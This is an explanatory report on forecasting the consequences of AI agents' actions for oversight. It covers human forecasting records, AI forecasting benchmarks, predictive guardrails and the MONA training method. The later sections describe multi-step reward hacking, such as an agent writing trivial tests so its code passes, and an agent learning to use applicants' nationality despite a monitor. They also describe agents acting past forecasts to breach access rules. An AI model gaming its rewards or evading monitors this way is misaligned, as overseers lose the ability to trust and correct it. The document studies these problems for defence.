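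Even good discrimination can produce many false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that acting whenever a specialist's five-year forecast of proliferation reached 30 percent would have caught 82 percent of the cases that happened and raised an alarm in 4 percent of those that didn't. But the specialists made 281 forecasts about countries that did not declare and only 11 about one that did, so there would have been about 11 false alarms and 9 correct ones. An overseer who blocks an agent's actions based on forecasts of rare harm should expect something similar.

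The forecasters also tended to underestimate how quickly risk accumulates. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Most people who put the five-year risk at 10 percent or more gave lower figures for longer periods than this formula implies. The same arithmetic applies to an overseer who approves an agent's actions one at a time. If each of 100 independent actions has a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one of them does is 63 percent.

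These results are weak evidence of how far ahead people can predict in general, because Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that change slowly. Each variable had to change in between 5 and 25 percent of cases over 25 years. They left out questions such as who would be president of the United States in 25 years, which they thought far-fetched to ask. They describe the study as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history", and the samples were tiny. The study does refute the claim that nobody can forecast any political event 25 years ahead with skill, but a purchasing agent's effects on prices, staff and customers mostly change faster than national borders.

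### Faster questions and older records

The larger project, which Tetlock described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, covered subjects such as elections, economic growth and defence spending. Experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Luke Muehlhauser checked the book's figures for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and found that accuracy declined less with time than he had expected. Experts predicted only about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes on forecasts of one or two years, and about 13 percent on longer ones, mostly three to five years. People often cite the book, however, as evidence that expert accuracy falls to chance within about five years.

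Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project ran forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, mostly with questions that closed within six months. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants were no better than chance at putting more than 50 percent probability on the right answer. The project's best performers, whom it called superforecasters, were clearly better than chance at that range, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. How far ahead these questions could be forecast therefore depended on who was forecasting, and the superforecasters' record doesn't show where their limit was.

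Muehlhauser had hoped to learn more from decades-old forecasts, but he found most of them impossible to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988" gave no standard of reliability. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so readers can't tell confident forecasts from tentative ones. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, researchers had two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Most forecasts also lacked a simple baseline for comparison, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make.

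Open Philanthropy had the same problem with its own forecasts about grants. Muehlhauser explains that most were imprecise because the factors that mattered most to the decision were impossible or too laborious to state precisely. An overseer is likely to have this problem too. The lamp firm's owner can score the forecast "the crate will arrive by day 10", but may care more about whether the new supplier will be good to work with.

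### AI forecasters against the best people

An overseer can now use AI forecasters instead of human ones. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. It projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

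It happened slightly sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often concern one-off events. In preliminary results on questions generated from data series such as share prices, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

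However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them to compare people with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human baseline fixed in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the autumn.

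*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price on market questions. Of the 527 forecasters it had tested by 11 August 2026, none had reliably beaten that price after a correction for the number of tests, so copying the price would have been a strong strategy. An overseer has no market price to copy when predicting an outcome as specific as whether a particular box of lampshades will arrive broken.

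The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having people and AI systems, or bots, answer the same new questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. For a yes-or-no question its head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened),

so zero is a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for a team of the ten best bots against ten professionals as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did. At −0.26 the difference is about 0.3 percent, far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer. In a separate contest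 open to both, the Metaculus Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, as de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noted.

All this parity is on short-range questions. Metaculus's spring questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, resolved within about five months. No AI system could yet have a scored record of real forecasts made ten years ahead.

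### How AI accuracy changes with lead time

Researchers can test long-range forecasts sooner in simulated worlds. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete for territory and technology. Models read a written report of a game at turn 60 and answered questions about later turns, and then the game continued. Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models did at both longer ranges. The average error in numerical forecasts, such as a civilisation's number of cities, was nearly five times as large at 210 turns as at 30.

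The models made almost no mistakes about the situation at turn 60 itself, so they had no trouble reading the reports. But each question had only one outcome, which could have been a fluke. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a larger study published in November, replayed each saved situation about 1,000 times with different random numbers, so that it could compare a forecast with the actual probability of an event in the simulated world. It tested 24 models on a city simulator, an epidemic simulator and Freeciv.

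Numerical forecasts again got worse with lead time. In the city simulator, the error beyond what chance made unavoidable rose from 0.028 at three game years to 0.050 at ten, on a standardised scale. In Freeciv it more than doubled between turns 90 and 210. No model there beat a simple rule that added the change seen in other games to the current value; the rule's error was 0.070 and the best model's was 0.402. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the rule used information from the later stages of other games, and Lee and colleagues ran most of the models at their lowest reasoning settings.

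The models set their upper estimates too low at long range. Lee and colleagues asked them for a value that the outcome should exceed only 25 percent of the time. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded that value 55.8 percent of the time. In real records of measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962, case counts 20 weeks ahead exceeded it 82.3 percent of the time. An overseer who asks a model for the plausible upper end of a cost or a harm may therefore get a figure that is much too low.

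The models erred in the opposite direction on rare events. On 940 questions about the simulated cities, the events had an average probability of 1.5 percent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent. More capable models overestimated the probabilities less. If the lamp firm's owner trusted such forecasts, the rule of blocking any purchase with more than a 1 percent chance of a $20,000 loss would stop almost every purchase.

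### Predicting an event and predicting an effect

Nearly all of these records concern forecasts of whether an event would happen, such as a country testing a bomb or a company filing for a stock-market listing. But an overseer who approves or blocks an action needs to predict its effect, which is the difference between what happens if the agent acts and what happens if it doesn't, and only one of those outcomes can be observed.

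Suppose the owner can usually forecast the firm's annual profit to within $5,000, and the new glass supplier would save $1,500 a year. To predict the effect of switching, the owner needs to forecast profit with each supplier. If the errors in the two forecasts were independent, the typical error in their difference would be $5,000 × √2, or about $7,100. That is nearly five times the saving, so the owner's good record of forecasting profits would not help in choosing a supplier.

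But the errors are probably not independent. If the owner misjudges the demand for lamps, both forecasts will be wrong by about the same amount, and most of the error will cancel when one is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.98 between the errors, the typical error in the difference is $5,000 × √(2 × 0.02) = $1,000. An effect can therefore be easier to predict than an event. However, the owner cannot check that correlation against the firm's accounts, because only one of the two years happened.

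A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, but it can mislead as an estimate of one event's effect on the other. In an example from *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), someone might correctly forecast that the economy is more likely to be bad after a Democratic victory, but only because voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already bad. Likewise, an agent may propose new suppliers mainly when the old ones are starting to fail. The firm's records could then show that late deliveries often follow a switch, even if switching makes them less common.

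Alexander reports that researchers have suggested AI forecasters could estimate the effect more closely by making many conditional forecasts that hold other circumstances fixed. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine. The method works only if someone has listed the circumstances that matter. About a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

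Lee and colleagues tested conditional forecasts by asking models a question about a Freeciv game, telling them one true fact about the game's later course, and asking the question again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. But they judged how far to move so poorly that, on average, the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

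A simulator can also show what would have happened without an intervention. In the epidemic model, Lee and colleagues ran the same outbreak with and without a vaccination campaign that covered 25, 50 or 90 percent of the population. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. In the version without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 beat a forecast from standard epidemic equations that used only information in the report. The study comes close to testing forecasts of an intervention's effect, but it scored predictions of the number of infections under vaccination, not the number that vaccination prevented. A model could therefore score well by predicting the outbreak accurately while misjudging the vaccine's effect.

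A firm with hundreds of similar orders could choose suppliers at random for some of them and compare the results. The comparison would estimate the average effect of switching suppliers, which is a good start for routine decisions. The owner still wouldn't know the effect of a particular three-month order, and few firms would want to randomise a decision that could ruin them.

### Holding people to account for process or results

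It is also hard to judge a decision in hindsight because history happens only once. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody will ever know whether the annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5 percent or a billion times smaller. On average, the proliferation specialists put the ten-year risk at 5 percent and the generalists put it at 13 percent. The specialists scored better because no war occurred, but they would have scored worse with the same reasoning if one had occurred in those ten years.

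People still judge decisions by their results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a doctor who decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. Participants rated the decision more highly if they read that the patient had survived than if he had died. They had all the information the doctor had, so the result was no further evidence of the decision's quality. Participants who were asked said that results shouldn't affect such ratings, but results affected theirs. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with nearly 700 people and found the bias again.

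For an overseer who can't see everything the agent saw, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. How strong that evidence is depends on how often careful and careless decisions turn out badly. Suppose that careful purchasing leads to a bad order 8 percent of the time and careless purchasing 24 percent of the time, and that the owner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the agent is careless. One bad order raises this to 43 percent. One good order lowers it only to 17 percent, so a single success gives the owner little reason to relax.

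*Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) found that people's judgments benefited when they expected to answer for their methods, but tended to become noisier when they expected to answer for their results. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review, similarly concluded that people think more carefully if they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and which cares about accuracy and how they reached their answer.

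In later experiments, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability improved judgments when each piece of evidence simply added to or subtracted from the answer, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on another. Explaining a method seems to encourage people to use rules they can put into words, which is less useful if the task doesn't follow such rules.

In the experiment closest to an overseer's problem, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for reasoning shared more useful knowledge, which improved the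 accuracy of others who read it. Holding forecasters accountable for both kept some of the benefits of each.

The difference from the earlier laboratory work probably has a lot to do with feedback. In a ten-month tournament, many questions resolve while forecasters can still learn from them. The long-range tasks for which Ought recommended supervising process lack this feedback. All these experiments also concern people, who may become anxious or defensive when they expect to be judged, and training changes an AI system in other ways. The experiments suggest that overseers of the lamp firm's agent should judge routine orders partly by results, since dozens arrive every month, and ask for a full explanation of the three-month glass order before anyone places it.

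## Tests of systems that predict what an agent's action will do

An overseer can leave the forecasting to a predictive guardrail, which is software that checks every action before the agent takes it. The guardrail uses a world model, usually a language model, to predict how an action would change the situation. The world model receives the current situation, the proposed action and the safety rules, and also predicts which rules the agent would break. The guardrail then allows the action, blocks it, or returns it to the agent for revision.

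At the lamp firm, a guardrail might predict that the three-month glass order would use up the money for lamp bases, and send the order back with advice to ask for a smaller first delivery. The guardrail makes a prediction like this at every step, so tests of predictive guardrails are fairly direct evidence of how well the consequences of agents' actions can be predicted.

### Four guardrails and their reported gains

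An agent setting up a Python project may upgrade the computer's system-wide version of Python. The upgrade fixes the immediate error, so a guardrail that checks only the current step would probably allow it. But other programs may depend on the old version, and repairing the damage can mean reinstalling the system. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail to catch this kind of delayed harm. A language model predicts the next screen and, separately, the action's longer-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle that the agent can't undo. A fixed rule turns the predicted violations into a risk score, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the agent has to revise its action and its plan.

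SafePred predicts an action's long-term effect as one general description. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable when screens keep changing or an attacker interferes. They report a safety rate of over 97.6 percent on two tests and up to 21.4 percent better task performance than guardrails that don't forecast. The 21.4 percent figure comes from a test in which attackers hide instructions in web pages. Chen and colleagues class those attacks as short-term risks, so the figure isn't evidence about delayed harm.

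*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran SafePred on four other tests, where it did much worse. SafePred raised an alarm in only 15 to 38 percent of unsafe runs and took 7 to 19 seconds per check. The paper's own guardrail takes about 25 milliseconds per check. It uses a small network that compresses the run so far into a fixed-length list of numbers, predicts how the proposed action will change them, and estimates the risk of immediate harm and of harm that is building up.

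On a test of slowly accumulating risk, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 percent of unsafe runs, on average 3.63 actions ahead. Judging by the published percentages, the test included only about 30 unsafe runs. These came from the same collection as the training data. On a test of mostly immediate hazards, which Lin and colleagues had not used for training, DreamGuard intervened early in 34.8 percent of unsafe runs, though immediate hazards give less warning.

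DreamGuard's training data assigns a higher risk to the actions just before a hazard, so the system learns which sequences of actions tend to lead to one. This is closer to applying a base rate for a type of situation than to simulating the future, so it doesn't require predicting events in detail. An agent that has found a confidential file and moved it into a shared folder, for example, is in a risky position even if no one can predict its next command.

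In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present a guardrail for phone agents that predicts only one step ahead. It screens the user's instruction, then describes in words what the screen will show after each proposed tap. They tested it on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks, using a score that counts completing a high-risk task as four times as bad as refusing a low-risk one. For an agent running on Qwen3-VL, a small model that reads images and text, the score fell from 0.347 to 0.135 (lower is better).

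The published scores imply that the agent completed about 13 percent of high-risk tasks, down from about 43 percent. It also refused about 17 percent of low-risk tasks, up from zero, and completed 34 percent of them, down from 42 percent. On yes-or-no questions about what the next screen would show after a single action, the world model was right 76.2 percent of the time and people were right 83.2 percent of the time.

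In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to write a short forecast of how a run will continue and then use that forecast to judge whether the run is safe. The training rewarded forecasts that matched the simulated continuation and led to correct verdicts. Across four tests, attacks and other unsafe behaviour succeeded 7.1 percent of the time with this guard, 23.0 percent on average with six other defences, and 39.7 percent with none. The largest gain was on a test of long-range planning, where the rate fell from 84.2 percent without a guard to 7.5 percent with it.

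### Forecasting several actions ahead

Xiong and colleagues also limited how much of each run the guard could see. Averaged over three tests, unsafe behaviour succeeded 28.0 percent of the time when the guard saw only the first quarter of the run. The rate fell to 17.5 percent with half the run, 12.1 percent with three quarters and 7.2 percent with the whole run. Lead time explains only part of this difference, because a guard that sees less of the run also has less evidence and may not yet have seen the malicious email, for example.

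Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the forecasts separately from the guardrails that use them. They took recorded runs of agents in simulated digital workflows and household tasks, and stopped each run at a proposed action. A model then received the history, the proposed action and some safety rules, and predicted whether a particular action in the run would be risky and which rules it would break. That action could be the proposed one or a later one, up to five actions ahead in the digital workflows and two in the household tasks.

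In one example, an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version containing forbidden personal details, and then acknowledges that the job is done. A forecaster who sees only the proposal to inspect the report should mark the third action as risky and the fourth as safe. Each label covers only one action, even though the harm from publishing continues.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models and scored them on several measures. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Risk recall is the share of risky actions that the model flags. Policy agreement is the share of cases marked as risky by either the model or the record in which both name at least one of the same broken rules.

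For several models, recall and policy agreement dropped sharply on actions after the proposed one, while accuracy stayed fairly steady. With Qwen3.5-27B in the digital workflows, recall and policy agreement were lower at every later action than at the first, whichever rules and forecasting method Zhao and colleagues used. The decline was uneven, and some models' scores in the household tasks recovered at the later actions. Qwen-AgentWorld, which its developers trained to simulate agents' surroundings, kept fairly stable recall in the digital workflows when it judged the later action directly.

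When most actions are safe, a model's accuracy can barely change while its recall falls sharply. Suppose that 10 actions in 100 are risky. For the proposed action, a model catches 8 of the 10 and raises 5 false alarms, which gives 93 percent accuracy and 80 percent recall. For an action five steps later, it catches 2 and raises 1 false alarm, so accuracy falls only to 91 percent, but recall falls to 20 percent. A model that marked every action as safe would be 90 percent accurate, so skill relative to that baseline falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

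Predicting the steps in between did not reliably improve verdicts on later actions. Zhao and colleagues compared a model's direct verdicts on a later action with verdicts it reached by predicting the continuation one step at a time. With the full rules, the step-by-step method gave Qwen3.5-27B higher accuracy on the sixth action in the digital workflows, but lower recall and policy agreement. Giving models the full rules for the task sometimes improved recall and agreement, so models probably missed some risks because they lacked information about what counted as a violation.

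This design cannot show why forecasts of later actions were worse, because each case has only one recorded continuation. Suppose that, after inspecting the report, the agent would publish the personal details in half of all possible runs. A forecaster who knew this exactly would still have to answer yes or no, and would be wrong half the time. Low recall can therefore come from a poor model or from an outcome that was not yet determined. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying each simulated situation many times.

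The design also can't separate how well the forecaster predicts the agent's next choice from how well it predicts the world's response. In the report example, the forecaster mainly has to guess whether the agent will remove the personal details. In a purchasing task, the supplier's reply might matter more. A test could separate the two by telling the forecaster what the agent will do and scoring only the predicted response. The current test also covers only forecasts of later events. Testing forecasts of an action's effects would require comparing runs with and without the proposed action, because inspecting a report doesn't cause the later violation.

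The set of cases also changes with lead time, since only runs with at least five more actions can supply a label for the sixth. An overseer who must use today's models can treat the drop in recall as a practical limit, whatever its cause. The cause matters to someone deciding whether to pay for a better model, which would help only if the future can be predicted better than current models predict it.

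### How long language-model simulations stay consistent

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested whether a world model can replace an environment throughout a task. They trained two small language models on tens of thousands of recorded runs to predict the text an agent would see after each action. They then had agents attempt whole tasks inside the simulation and replayed the same actions in the actual environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when working in the actual environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that the replayed actions succeeded as often as actions chosen in the actual environment.

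With one of the two models, the average ratio was 0.96 in a text-based household, 0.91 in a set of science tasks and 0.92 in a text adventure, but 0.67 in an online shop. Yet the model predicted the shop's next page exactly 79 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the next message in the text adventure. Small wording errors therefore don't necessarily make a run fail, and accuracy at each step is a poor guide to whether a whole plan will work.

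In the shop, the model had trouble mainly because search results varied too much for it to predict. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. For the lamp firm, this suggests fetching the supplier's actual quote before simulating the rest of the purchase.

A simulation can also fail because the agent in it behaves unlike the agents in its training data. When Li and colleagues trained the science simulation only on runs by GPT-4o, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. Training it on the same number of runs from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. This is another reason to recheck a simulator whenever the agent changes.

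These ratios cover whole tasks, so they don't show how many actions ahead a system can predict. The environments are also software with no independent people in them. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes a harder test, using records of Diplomacy, a board game in which rival players move at the same time. After five steps of simulation, most models almost never predicted the board exactly, though a single misplaced piece counted as a failure. Errors built up especially when the models didn't know the other players' moves, which suggests that other people's choices cause much of the difficulty. Errors built up less after the models were trained on records of the game.

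According to the same work, logs alone cannot establish the effect of an action that nobody took. A simulator trained on a firm's purchasing records therefore has to extrapolate when it predicts the result of a choice the firm never made.

The accuracy a simulation needs depends on the decision. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes judging a simulation by whether the agent makes the same decision as it would in the real environment, rather than by how closely the text matches. It also reports that training for this improved longer simulations in some settings, though the gains varied. An overseer could similarly check whether a simulation leads to the same verdict as the real outcome would. A simulated email from the glass supplier could be worded entirely wrong without affecting the owner's decision, but one wrong digit in the minimum order could lead the owner to approve a purchase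 they would otherwise reject.

### Safety gains and costs in running agents

Zhao and colleagues also ran four agents with and without a guardrail that checked actions before they took effect. In most of the tests, the same model was both agent and forecaster. The safety score for digital workflows measures how well the agent stayed within its limits on tools, files and information, and the completion score gives partial credit for unfinished work. Both run from 0 to 100. The last column shows the share of household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety. Each cell shows the result without the guardrail, then with it.

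| Agent | Safety, digital | Completion, digital | Safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail made all four agents safer in the digital workflows, but two of them completed noticeably less work. In the household tasks, only Gemini-3.7-Flash clearly benefited. Averaged across models, the guardrail raised the number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) per task to 6.3 times the original in the digital workflows and 3.2 times in the household tasks. An overseer would need evidence from the kind of work the agent does to justify that increase.

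In another version, the agent could ask for a forecast but was free to ignore it. The digital safety score fell for two agents and rose for the other two, by at most 2.6 points. Agents asked for a forecast in 25 to 47 percent of digital workflows. They usually changed their proposed action afterwards, but at most 20 percent of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Much of the guardrail's benefit therefore seems to come from its ability to block actions.

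### Scrambled forecasts and correct ones

Zhao and colleagues then altered the guardrail's output to test whether the forecast's content mattered. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B in the digital workflows.

| Feedback to the agent | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text, original verdict | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast and verdict | 90.1 | 13.7 |
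| Observed result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Replacing the explanation with unrelated text increased the safety gain. The guardrail still used the original forecast to decide whether to block each action, so forecasting may still have contributed to that gain. But the result shows that blocking actions was enough to keep the agent within the rules, even without a sensible explanation. The agent did complete less work without that explanation, presumably because it didn't know what to change. With Gemini-3.7-Flash as the agent, however, removing, replacing or garbling the explanation lowered both safety and completion.

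Reversing the forecasts made the guardrail block actions it had predicted to be safe and allow those it had predicted to be risky, yet the safety score rose to 90.1. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the safety score reached 100, but the completion score was 4.7. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so any claim that a guardrail improves safety needs a completion score. The lamp firm's record of avoiding bad orders needs one as well, because an agent that has stopped ordering would also avoid them.

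For the trial runs in the last row, the guardrail executed each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the current situation, and checked what happened. This removed the error in predicting the immediate result, but Qwen3.5-27B was no safer than with ordinary forecasts, and violations continued later in the runs. Each check covered only one action, so it could show that opening a customer file broke no rule, but not what the agent would do with the contents afterwards.

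Correct information from sandbox results raised Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7, but hardly changed GLM-5.3-Flash's scores. The accuracy of next-step forecasts can therefore matter much more in one system than in another.

Xiong and colleagues ran a similar check by giving their guard a summary of what actually happened later in each run. On average over three tests, this reduced the success rate of unsafe behaviour only from 7.2 to 5.2 percent. The written forecasts were useful, since removing them raised the rate to 12.3 percent. But more than two thirds of the failures that occurred with forecasts would have occurred even with perfect foresight, because the guard still misjudged those cases when given the outcome.

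In one of Zhao and colleagues' household runs, a guardrail identified a danger but still let the agent go ahead. The agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so it proposed pouring again. This time the world model's output included the fact that the strip was still live but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The guardrail allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

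### Agents that ignore or misread forecasts

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested nine models that read images and text, using four kinds of task: crossing a grid without falling into holes, finding a place in a simulated home, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets. Before acting, an agent could try any action in an exact copy of the environment and see the result. These forecasts were always correct, so forecast errors could not explain why an agent gained nothing from them.

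Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 used the copy in only 21 percent of tasks, and the smallest Qwen model in only 7 percent. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average performance dropped further on every kind of task.

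In the failed runs, agents often repeated the same actions, kept replanning without making progress, or misread the simulation's results. Agents that ran more simulations tended to do worse, although this may be partly because they ran more of them when they were already stuck. Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons for failure, so the exact share of each is uncertain.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use forecasts better, but some evidence suggests that the reluctance persists. When forecasts were optional in Zhao and colleagues' household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one. In some digital workflows, other agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to do what they had already prepared. One filed a compliance report after such a forecast, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

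Qian and colleagues noticed that agents similarly tended to use simulation to confirm a first guess. They suggest that an agent should propose several options, simulate each and compare the results. For the glass order, the agent would forecast the results of making the three-month purchase, placing a smaller trial order, and staying with the current supplier. A forecast for the three-month purchase alone might look acceptable even if one of the alternatives was clearly better.

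Forecasts were more useful when agents used them for one decision they couldn't reverse. Li and colleagues tested agents in an online shop where checking out ended the task, so a wrong purchase was final. The agents simulated the checkout first and kept shopping if the world model predicted failure. With up to four of these checks, success rates rose for all seven agents, including from 29.4 to 33.9 percent for GPT-4o and from 51.0 to 53.8 percent for GPT-5. Allowing up to 50 checks raised GPT-4o's rate to 36.7 percent but cut GPT-5's to 51.5 percent. The forecast covered only whether the agent had chosen the right product, which could be confirmed immediately, and not whether the product would arrive intact.

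## Training experiments on foresight, hindsight and approval

An overseer who approves a single order uses a forecast once, but in training the overseer's verdicts serve as rewards over thousands of attempts, and the agent changes in whatever way raises those rewards. If the overseer's forecasts are wrong in a consistent way, the agent tends to learn to exploit the error. Researchers have tested two seemingly contradictory remedies. In one, the agent learns only from the results an overseer expects. In the other, the overseer judges only after seeing real or simulated results.

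### Training on one step at a time

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method for preventing reward hacks that take several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a hack as multi-step if at least two actions are each necessary for the high reward. For example, the lamp firm's agent might persuade the owner to record deliveries from suppliers' dispatch notes, and then choose suppliers who send those notes early. Each action looks harmless, but together they earn the agent a score it doesn't deserve.

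Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such combinations. Let r₀ be the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on up to r_T at the end of the task. With a discount factor γ, ordinary training favours the action that maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T.

MONA favours the action that maximises

r₀ + A₀,

where A₀ is the overseer's approval. This is the overseer's estimate, before any results are in, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

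The agent still earns rewards for later actions, but those rewards no longer affect what it learns about the present action. At the lamp firm, the reward for a request to switch to dispatch notes would depend only on the owner's opinion of that request, so high delivery scores the following month would not reinforce it.

In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of an agent's foresight. One is the reward, when the person who sets it considers the future. The other is optimization over a whole task, which can produce plans that nobody understands. MONA keeps only the first. An overseer may run a prediction market on an action's consequences or spend thousands of hours researching them, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens when the agent acts.

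Farquhar and colleagues prove that this training gives the agent no incentive to control later situations or later rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, so it may learn to make a bad proposal sound good. The proof also does not rule out multi-step hacks. The agent could stumble on one whose steps all look good, or it could acquire goals that its training did not reward.

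### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for each programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness and validity but, by design, not for whether they covered enough cases. The code's score was the share of those tests it passed, less a small penalty for length. Both training methods used the same scores. The only difference was that under MONA the code's score did not affect how the model learned to write tests.

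The test-writing score had a weight of 0.1. Suppose thorough tests score 0.09 after weighting and the code then passes 60 percent of them, for a total of 0.69. Trivial tests score 0.07, but the code passes all of them, for a total of 1.07. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests, whereas MONA favours the thorough ones because it uses only the test-writing score.

After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. It scored better than the MONA agent on its own tests but worse on high-quality tests that Farquhar and colleagues had held back. The MONA agent also tried trivial tests during training, but didn't learn to rely on them.

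The overseer in this experiment never detected the hack. MONA prevented narrow tests even though the scoring model was not told to look for them. Farquhar and colleagues told the agent to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. They believe this subtly affected what the agent explored and learned.

In the second experiment, an agent assessed synthetic loan applications, with a monitor to discourage it from using the applicant's nationality. The agent learned to use nationality despite the monitor with ordinary training, but not with MONA. In both experiments, the agent with ordinary training also received a score for its first step. Step-level rewards, which researchers also use to train models in mathematics, therefore don't prevent multi-step hacks if earlier steps are still credited with later rewards.

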